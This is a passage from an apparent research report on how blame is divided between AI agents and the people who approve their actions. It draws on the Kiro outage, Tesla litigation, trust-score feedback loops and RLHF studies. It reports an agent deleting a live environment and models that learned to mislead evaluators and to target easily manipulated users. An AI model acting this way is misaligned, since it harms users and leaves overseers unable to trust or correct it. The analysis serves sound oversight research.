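where *U* is the expected value of an option, given what the person knew. The best option scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to zero.

In one example, a system marks an item as a signal, and the person should accept the item if the system is right. The chance that the system is right is 72% based on its verdict alone, but only 1% based on the person's own observation alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, and the person's share of the information is 79%. Accepting the item has an expected value of −8.4 points and rejecting it 7.6, so rejecting it scores 1. The item turns out to be a signal, and the person loses 20 points, but the score stays at 1 because the measure is designed to avoid outcome bias.

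A practical flaw is that the reasonableness score depends on the units. Suppose a good action is worth 1 point, a harmful one loses 20, and blocking is worth 0. Approving a proposal with a 10% chance of harm has an expected value of −1.1, so its reasonableness is about 0.33. Multiplying all the values by 10 changes only the units, but the score falls to about 0.00002. Douer and Meyer note that most choices score close to zero or one, and attribute this to the exponential formula. Comparing the expected values directly would be safer.

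The measure also takes the approver's information as given. Like Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, it therefore requires a separate judgement about what the approver should have read.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

The model predicts what a rational person would do. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested how closely real people match that prediction by asking students to act as quality inspectors. Students saw a rectangle on a screen and judged from its length whether it represented a sound or defective item. The lengths of sound and defective items overlapped, so some mistakes were unavoidable. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict, which could also be wrong.

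In the first experiment, 60 students each made 100 decisions with a weak system (69% of items classified correctly) and 100 with a strong one (87%). The researchers also made the visual task hard for half the students and easy for the others by changing how much the lengths overlapped, to match the two systems' sensitivities. They calculated each student's share of influence from the second 50 decisions with each system, and asked the students to rate their own contribution.

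In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard version with two strong systems. One weighed errors as the students did. The other put far more weight on not passing defective items, and gave a red light to 65% of the sound ones.

| Person and system | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak person, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak person, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
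| Strong person, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong person, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak person, strong system (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak person, strong but overcautious system | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model ranked the six situations well, with a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages. But it greatly underestimated the contribution of weak participants with a strong system, predicting 12% when they contributed more than 40% in both experiments. These participants relied too much on their own judgment. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, below the system's 2.3 alone, so they would have done better to follow the system's light every time.

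These students relied on automation too little, whereas Skitka's students and Anthropic's testers relied on it too much. The inspectors had only one task, saw their own evidence on every trial and learned immediately whether they were right. An approver with hundreds of prompts and other work has none of these advantages. The experiment still shows that a higher human share can mean worse decisions, but it doesn't show that approvers distrust agents.

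Participants' sense of responsibility closely followed their measured share, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six averages. However, their sense of responsibility seemed to depend more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. An approver who wrongly believes an agent is excellent may feel less responsible than they should.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, an operator presses a button that floods the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports that a full tank is empty, but 99.975% of the alerts are correct. Cleaning a tank that still contains milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels, and a needless inspection costs 750.

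The operators thought they could judge a tank's state correctly about 90% of the time without the sensor. But even when an operator believes the tank is full, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. Inspecting the tank would then cost about 748 shekels on average, and cleaning it immediately would cost about 11. The best policy is always to obey the alert, so the operator's share in the model is zero.

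Douer and colleagues asked five people at the dairy to rate how responsible an operator was for ruining about 2,000 litres of milk by obeying a false alert. The control-room operator among them assigned little responsibility, while the other four, including two senior managers, assigned a great deal. The researchers conclude that managers may unfairly blame operators for correctly trusting a reliable system, though they describe the ratings as anecdotal.

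The managers may have had a point in this case. The shift supervisor had filled the tank only half an hour before the alert, and a full tank normally lasts about four hours. Inspection becomes worthwhile when the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%, and the recent filling could well have raised the chance that far. The supervisor was away from the control room, but the operator could have called to ask. Always obeying the alert may be the best policy on average, but it can still be wrong when someone nearby has decisive information.

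### When behaviour changes

Entropy calculations also assume that people and systems behave consistently over time. Douer and Meyer used only the second 50 decisions with each system because participants were still learning during the first 50. They advise analysts to restrict the calculation to stable periods, and to treat the results with caution where that isn't possible.

Approval gates often don't meet this condition. A new version of the agent can change its mistakes overnight, and the approver's attention can fade within a session, as may have happened with Anthropic's testers. Suppose an approver blocks 10% of the 16 kinds of action at random in the morning and none in the afternoon. The approver's share is 0.12 in the morning and zero in the afternoon, but combining the two gives 0.07, which is accurate for neither. A Shapley charge based on a single miss rate can have the same problem,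 because that rate may not match the approver's actual miss rate at any time of day.

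## How people, companies and the law assign blame

Few organisations calculate a Shapley value after a real failure. More often, the company names a cause within days and outsiders form their own view. Occasionally, a jury divides the damages.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a tool that helps Amazon's cloud customers track their spending went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change the system. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

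Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming user error in setting up access controls, not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The company had already told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

Neither account shows that anyone approved the deletion itself. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon described Kiro's default behaviour but not what happened in this session. The engineer may have accepted a prompt that mentioned the deletion, given Kiro general permission earlier, or never seen a prompt. The newspaper also reported that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, a check that Amazon would normally require and that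 is separate from Kiro's own prompt.

The missing detail determines whether the outage belongs on an approver's record. If the engineer saw the deletion and accepted it, the engineer missed a bad proposal from the agent. If the permissions let the deletion run without a prompt, no approver missed anything, and the human share of the fault would lie with whoever set the permissions. In both cases the agent chose a harmful action, which should count against it.

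Published accounts disagree about what to blame for the outage. A third version appears in *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

| Account | Stated cause | Record it would charge |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The engineer's permissions were too broad | The user's |
| Employees quoted by the Financial Times | Kiro chose the deletion, and engineers let it work without intervention | The agent's and the engineers' |
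| OECD monitor | The AI system malfunctioned | The agent's |

The monitor's entry deserves the least weight. Its text is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. The entry also calls the changes unauthorised, although the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes.

Amazon is right that the permissions would have let a person delete the environment too, but that doesn't show that a person would have done so. The permissions made the deletion possible and the agent selected it, so both were causes under the but-for test. To show that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need to compare how often engineers and agents with the same permissions make destructive changes. It told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but its statement doesn't include that comparison.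 Amazon also has a commercial interest in the question because it sells Kiro. The employees who disputed its account were anonymous, and some of Amazon's staff were sceptical of its push to use AI tools.

Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that the company hadn't said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A company can add a reviewer much faster than it can improve an agent's judgement, so the new rule doesn't prove that the missing reviewer caused the outage. Under the rule, there may be a named approver to blame for the next such failure.

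Even the number of incidents was in dispute. Amazon called the report of a second event affecting its cloud division "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. By that account, the incident still counts as Amazon's, though it belongs on another division's record.

A later incident at Amazon's online shop is a clearer example of a person accepting a bad suggestion. In March 2026, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error and said the cause was unrelated to AI, which in effect blames only the approver. If the tool and the engineer had separate records, the bad advice would count against the tool and the decision to follow it would count against the engineer.

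It is also unclear how widespread such cases were. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Fortune (2026), an internal Amazon document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference disappeared before the meeting for which Amazon had prepared it. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

### The moral crumple zone

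When technology fails, people tend to blame the nearest person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who serves as a moral crumple zone takes the blame for technology they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. A presidential commission called their actions the main factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, though it also criticised their training,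 their procedures and the design of the control room. An approver who accepts "remove the duplicate servers" without a list of the servers has a similar problem, because the screen shows what the agent intends to do but not the state of the system.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Elish's idea to approvers. They imagine an agent that services loans and a person who reviews 300 of its proposals a day. The agent guesses each customer's sex from their name. In the simulated records, it proposes penalties such as freezing an account 6 percentage points more often for customers it takes to be women than for men with the same risk of default. A reviewer seeing one account at a time could hardly notice this pattern. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore treat the approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed, and would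 correct the agent's reasoning instead of relying on the reviewer to catch the effects.

But some approvers have real control. A full-time reviewer who handles 300 proposals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, nearly three times the median decision time with the best interface in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. If the prompt stated that the agent had relied on a guess about the customer's sex, that reviewer would have had time to object. Alexey Grigorev, who lost his course platform to `terraform destroy`, owned the servers and could have stopped the command or asked what it would delete. Calling him a crumple zone would understate his responsibility, and he didn't make excuses for himself.

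Elish's idea fits best when the approver lacked the authority to refuse or the information to see the danger. An investigator can check both by looking at the saved prompt and the approver's workload. The engineer in the Kiro case had more authority than Amazon intended, but the public accounts don't describe what information was on the screen.

Shifting blame away from the approver doesn't settle who should answer for the failure. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that it should be the principal, the person who deploys the agent and sets its rules. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's emails an hour. Reviewing each one would defeat the purpose of the agent, but the researcher can decide in advance what it may send and what it must refer to her. Because she could have taken precautions then, she owes others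 an explanation when something goes wrong, even if she wasn't at fault.

Whose reliability score should fall is a separate question. A more useful guide to it is where Baum and colleagues think such oversight can fail: the principal may specify the wrong rules, the system may translate them badly, the agent may break them, or the principal may miss the problem when inspecting the results. By Amazon's explanation, the Kiro outage was a failure in the rules, because the permissions were too broad. That kind of error shouldn't count against the approver unless the approver also set the permissions.

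### How outsiders divide blame

Experiments on blame don't show a consistent bias towards blaming either people or machines. Awad, Levine and colleagues tested the situation most like an approved failure in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a standby driver who could take over, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

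When an automated car heads for a pedestrian and its standby driver fails to intervene, the case resembles an agent making a bad proposal and its approver missing the error. The result therefore suggests that the public would blame the approver more than the agent. Awad and colleagues worried that this tendency would lead juries to react too weakly to faulty machines. However, a standby driver doesn't approve each manoeuvre and may have only a moment to react.

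Carro and Lagnado found the opposite pattern in some conditions of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, the bank-hacking study mentioned earlier. Three groups of between 52 and 56 people each read a different version and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100:

| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
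| Make money; the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| Neither; the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the first row, both the user and the AI did something wrong, and participants blamed the human more, as in the car experiment. In the second row, the user made a harmless request and only the AI did something plainly wrong, so it is unsurprising that participants blamed the AI more. However, Awad and colleagues studied driving mistakes, while Carro and Lagnado studied a crime.

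An approver falls between the first two rows because they accepted the agent's method but didn't suggest it. People would probably treat someone who knowingly approved the hacking much like the user who ordered it. They might be more lenient if the prompt had said only "generate revenue". The experiment had no approval step, so it can't show when people would become more lenient.

The direction of the bias in public judgements of blame varies between studies, so an organisation can't correct for it by a fixed amount. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of automated vehicles, by Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025), in which people blamed the systems more than the humans. In healthcare, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that people blamed humans and systems roughly equally. When Stuart and Kneer (2021) described a robot, a human and a corporation making the same farming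 decision, people blamed the robot least.

The judgements also depend on who else is included in the scenario. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, participants rated the developer as a major cause and lowered their causal rating of the user, but not of the AI. If an incident form lists only "agent" and "approver", respondents may therefore assign the approver blame that they would otherwise assign to the developer.

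People who oversee a system may judge their own responsibility differently. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into trouble, then had seven seconds to choose a way out or reject every option. The screen always showed six actions, of which a simulated AI made six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

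In the last video, every available action led to the drone crashing. Participants with only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups didn't differ significantly from one another. Having a choice therefore seems to have mattered more to people's sense of responsibility than being able to prevent the crash, though participants may not have known that every option would fail.

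The one-action version closely resembles an approval gate, since the participant could only accept or reject the AI's recommendation. But rejecting it left the drone in trouble, whereas rejecting a command to delete a database normally leaves the database intact. That may be why participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. An approver who can actually prevent harm might feel more responsible than these participants did.

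Limiting people to one action also led to better decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available before the final video. Limiting them to two or four actions made no significant difference to accuracy. Faas and colleagues report in their abstract that the blame people gave the AI did not differ between the groups, but their results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

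If approvers feel less responsible when they can only accept or reject, but the public blames them more than the machine, they may be surprised by the blame they receive after an accident. By then, it would be too late for the blame to make them check more carefully.

### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It would not usually apply to an ordinary coding agent. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

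The article also requires a design that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. Awareness may not be enough, since reminders to verify achieved little in Skitka's flight experiment. The power to reverse an output is also of little use to an approver who can't tell from the prompt that anything is wrong.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it planned to apply these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. A company needs to check which date now applies to its system.

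Requiring an overseer can create a convenient person to blame. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented. Having an overseer may also weaken the case for other safeguards. The liability sponge is close to Elish's crumple zone, except that here the law puts the person in that position.

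An agent that can do permanent damage still needs an approval step. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that reviewing actions afterwards is insufficient if their irreversible effects would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To keep approvals from delaying everything else, the system could pause the risky action and continue with any work that doesn't depend on it. Approvers would then have less reason to hurry, and it would be fairer to hold them to a demanding standard.

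Article 14 has no rule on who should pay when oversight fails. Darapaneni and colleagues treat oversight as a safety measure that doesn't change who is accountable. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, the company that decides how to use people's data remains accountable even if an employee approved the agent's action. An affected customer can therefore hold the company responsible, but the rule doesn't help the company decide whether to replace the agent or retrain the employee.

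### Comparative fault and the Tesla verdict

Under comparative fault, American juries sometimes assign a percentage of the responsibility for an injury to each person or company that contributed to it, and damages depend partly on those percentages. *Benavides v. Tesla* is an example in which a person was supposed to supervise an automated system.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot switched on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

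McGee admitted that he hadn't been driving safely. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom held that this didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also let a claim about inadequate warnings proceed, partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in the car's touchscreen manual. By the same reasoning, an agent's maker could share responsibility for an approver's misplaced trust if the maker's claims or poor warnings encouraged it.

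Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to the trade publication CBT News. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

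In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million if the court based them on Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that filed its own brief against the verdict, lists the appeal as pending.

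McGee wasn't asked to approve each of the car's actions, so the case isn't a ruling on approval gates. Darapaneni and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no court had yet divided responsibility between an agent's principal and the person who reviews its proposals. Many disputes may never require that division, because when a company runs the agent and employs the approver, an injured customer can usually claim from the company without proving which was more at fault. The division matters more when the company tries to recover its losses from the agent's supplier or from an outside firm that provided the reviewers.

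### Why a legal share is a poor reliability score

The 33% the jury assigned to Tesla is a share of responsibility for one crash. It can't be an error rate, because it doesn't account for how many journeys Autopilot completed safely. The jury could have reached the same figure whether the system failed once in a thousand such situations or once in a million.

A party's share of the blame also depends on how badly the other party behaved. Suppose an agent proposes the same disastrous deletion at two companies. At one, the approval prompt lists the live servers and the approver ignores the list, so a jury assigns 70% of the blame to the approver and 30% to the agent's maker. At the other, the prompt hides the servers, so a jury assigns 10% to the approver and 90% to the maker, three times as much as at the first company for the same mistake by the agent.

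Adding up many verdicts would still understate the agent's error rate, just as the equal split does. If a court assigned the agent 33% of each harm in the worked example, the agent's recorded error rate would be 1.0% instead of 4%.

The cases that do reach a verdict aren't representative either. In 2026, Tesla settled another lawsuit, over a fatal crash into a parked fire truck, before it reached a jury (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). A settlement ends the dispute without a finding on who was responsible. McGee had also settled with the victims, so he wasn't a defendant when the jury assigned him 67% of the blame, and Tesla had a strong incentive to emphasise his mistakes.

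The amount of money is an even worse guide. Marquette University Law School points out that in most states, a driver who was 67% responsible for their own injuries would collect nothing from Tesla. For a $1 million loss, Tesla's 33% share could therefore cost it $330,000 if the victim was a blameless bystander and nothing if the victim was the driver. More than four-fifths of the Benavides award was punitive damages, which a jury sets to punish a company's conduct, and that can include how it advertised the product.

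Court cases can still uncover facts that belong in a reliability record. In the Benavides case, an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and the judge later sanctioned the company, according to Electrek. Unlike the percentages alone, such data can help engineers work out what the system detected and when a driver could have intervened.

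## How charging rules feed back into trust and training

An organisation repeatedly uses an agent's trust score to decide how much to check its work, and each use changes the evidence behind the next score. The amount of checking affects how many errors approvers catch, and those catches go into the record used to calculate the next score. A charging rule that understates an agent's error rate can therefore lead an organisation to remove the checks that would have exposed the mistake.

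### Three loops in the worked example

The original approver in the worked example blocks 10 of the 40 bad proposals and 20 of the 960 good ones. If the organisation counts each approval as a success for the agent, as the Cloud Security Alliance does when deciding on promotions, the agent scores 97.0%, although 30 of its actions do harm. If the approver then tires and blocks only two bad proposals and four good ones, the score rises to 99.4% and the number of harmful actions rises to 38. The agent hasn't changed, but a manager who relies on the score will see an improvement and may decide that the agent needs even less checking.

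If only executed harms count against the agent, good checking makes it look safer than it is. With the strict approver, only four of every 1,000 proposals do harm, so the organisation removes the gate, and harms rise to 40 per 1,000. If people notice the damage, the organisation will probably restore the gate. The record will then recover, and removing the gate will look reasonable again. An organisation that kept alternating would average 22 harms per 1,000 proposals, more than five times as many as if it had left the strict approver in place.

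When only the approver is blamed for failures, the agent's record stays empty and the rule affects the approver's behaviour instead. An approver who is blamed for harms but not for false blocks is safest rejecting everything. At the earlier prices of $200 per harmful action and $10 per false block, that policy costs $9,600 per 1,000 proposals, compared with $8,000 for having no gate at all. An approver who rejected everything would soon lose the job, so the more likely result is a habit of rejecting anything unfamiliar. That gives colleagues a reason to bypass the gate, which could leave nobody checking the agent's actions.

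### When the loop settles and when it runs away

One equation covers both of the loops that run through the agent's score. Suppose the strict approver checks a share *c* of proposals, chosen at random, and the rest run unread. The organisation sets *c* in proportion to the agent's recorded error rate *r*, so that *c* = *k* × *r*, up to a maximum of 100%. The number *k* describes how strongly the organisation reacts to recorded errors. The next recorded error rate is then

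*r*ₜ₊₁ = *a* + *bk* × *r*ₜ,

where *a* is the rate the record would show with no checking, and *b* is how much that rate changes with full checking. The loop settles if *bk* lies between −1 and 1, because each round then changes the record by less than the round before. Beyond those limits the changes grow until checking reaches 0% or 100%, or swings back and forth.

If approvals count as successes, the recorded errors are the rejections. There are none without checking and 56 per 1,000 with full checking, so *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.056. An organisation with a *k* of 10 that starts by checking everything gets these results:

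| Round | Share of proposals checked | Approval rate | Harms per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.4% | 4 |
| 2 | 56% | 96.9% | 20 |
| 3 | 31% | 98.2% | 29 |
| 4 | 18% | 99.0% | 34 |
| 5 | 10% | 99.4% | 36 |

This loop settles at the point where nobody checks anything, the approval rate is 100% and all 40 bad proposals do harm. With a *k* above about 18, checking instead rises to 100% under the same equation, even though the agent is identical.

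If only executed harms count, the recorded rate is 4% without checking and 0.4% with full checking, so *a* is 0.04 and *b* is −0.036. With a *k* of 10, the organisation ends up checking about 29% of proposals and has about 29 harms per 1,000. With a *k* of 40, it overreacts in both directions, so checking alternates between 100% and 16% of proposals, and harms between four and 34 per 1,000. Removing the whole gate whenever the record looks good is an extreme form of the same overreaction.

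The general theory of such loops, in which predictions change what they predict, is called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects them to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. If the bank keeps retraining its model on the latest borrowers, it learns from data that its earlier predictions helped produce.

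Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* limits how much the data can shift when the model changes. The other two numbers describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, which retraining is meant to minimise. *γ* is a minimum for how strongly the loss curves around its lowest point, and *β* limits how quickly its slope changes. If *ε* is too large, retraining can fail to converge. If the trust score is the average recorded error rate, it minimises a squared loss for which *γ* and *β* are equal, and *ε* is the size of *bk*. The theorem then gives the same condition as the equation above, that *bk* must be smaller than 1 in size.

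One of their examples behaves like the gate that an organisation keeps removing and restoring. The outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each retrained model predicts the opposite of the outcomes it then produces, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes finding a stable point as the first algorithmic goal in managing performative predictions. Stability is a weak guarantee because a stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but another model might do better on the data that other model would produce. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. At an approval gate, the record may also count the wrong thing. When nobody checks, a score based on approvals correctly predicts no rejections but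 does not measure the 40 harms.

Using older data as well as the newest helps reduce the swings. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on both converges in a broader class of problems than retraining on the newest data alone. If the organisation with a *k* of 40 averaged each new harm rate equally with its previous score, it would settle at checking 66% of proposals, with about 16 harms per 1,000. But when approvals count as successes, the same averaging only slows the decline, because every new record still contains fewer rejections than the last.

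### Whether checking really falls as trust grows

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best evidence on how people change their checking. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Growing trust is a natural explanation, but there are others. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and Anthropic points out that some users may have taken time to set it up as they wanted. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who use it that much may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

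Less checking may also be the right response to a better agent. If an agent makes half as many bad proposals, an organisation can check less without suffering more harm. The loop is dangerous only when the score improves without the agent getting better. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

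The February study also found that people with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. On this more favourable reading, approval prompts decrease but useful attention may not.

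That reading is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people catch. People gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the rise may also come from users no longer seeing approval prompts, which leaves interrupting as their only way to object. An interruption can also come too late, after the agent has deleted the files.

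By June 2026, many users of Claude Code's command-line version had weakened its approval step. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which are nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

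These choices don't show why people made them. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted the automated check because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. This account is a customer story in a product announcement, but it suggests that people can abandon checks out of annoyance as well as trust. A more accurate trust score won't help someone who switched off the prompts because there were too many.

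The evidence for each link in the loop therefore varies:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Longer experience goes with less checking | Claude Code usage data | Measured in one product |
| A better score leads to less checking | Published promotion rules | Written into policies; its effect in practice is inferred |
| Less attention leads to fewer catches | Testers' block rate fell from 17% to 5% within sessions | Measured, but the cause is uncertain |
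| Fewer catches improve the score | Arithmetic | Certain if approvals count as successes |
| The whole loop repeats at a human approval gate | None yet | Inferred |

### Approvals as a training signal

An approval can change the agent if the developer uses that approval for training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many responses, and training makes the ones that earned a high reward more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgements, usually through a second model trained to predict them.

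Suppose the agent in the worked example earns one point for each approval and nothing for a rejection. The original approver accepts 97.9% of good proposals and 75% of bad ones, so a good proposal earns 0.23 points more on average than a bad one. The tired approver accepts 99.6% of good proposals and 95% of bad ones, which cuts the advantage to less than 0.05 points and weakens the agent's incentive to make good proposals.

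The agent could also raise its reward without making fewer mistakes. Turning all 40 bad proposals into good ones would raise its approval rate from 97.0% to 97.9%. Making the bad proposals look exactly like good ones would raise the rate by the same amount, but would increase the harms from 30 to about 39. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favour whichever the agent finds more easily, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

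In an early experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found the effect in human evaluators. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

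Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. These are miss rates in the sense used here, although the evaluators judged answers rather than actions.

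Carelessness doesn't explain the rise. People used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and tested them a little more. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the simple tests people wrote. Its wrong answers to the questions had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

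An organisation that charged every miss to the approver would record a sharp decline in these evaluators' performance, even though the change was in the model. Retraining the evaluators might have helped a little, but the model's training reward had caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often. The models were small and are now old, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current agents.

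An agent may also learn to treat some approvers differently from others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended that work to 11 models of different sizes. Half of the simulated users wanted encouragement for a harmful choice, such as taking up smoking to stay thin, or agreement with their political views. The researchers measured how much more harmfully a model treated these users than the rest. Larger models showed less of this harmful exploitation when acting as a life coach (a correlation of −0.84 with size), but more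 when giving general advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72).

The users were simulated and the models only talked to them, so this isn't a test of approval gates. But it suggests that neither a larger model nor a good average result guarantees safe training on approvals. If an agent learned to send its weakest proposals to the approver who rejects least, the average harm rate could hide a high rate for that approver. Comparing harm rates between approvers would reveal this if they receive similar tasks.

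### Products that learn from their users

Some products already learn from acceptances. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on which suggestions users accept and reject. Tab predicts the user's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion is a small proposal that the user can accept with one key and usually undo, so wrongly accepting one does much less harm than wrongly approving a database deletion.

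Cursor uses a broader set of user responses to train Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of good work than one that was merely accepted, because users have had some time to find mistakes.

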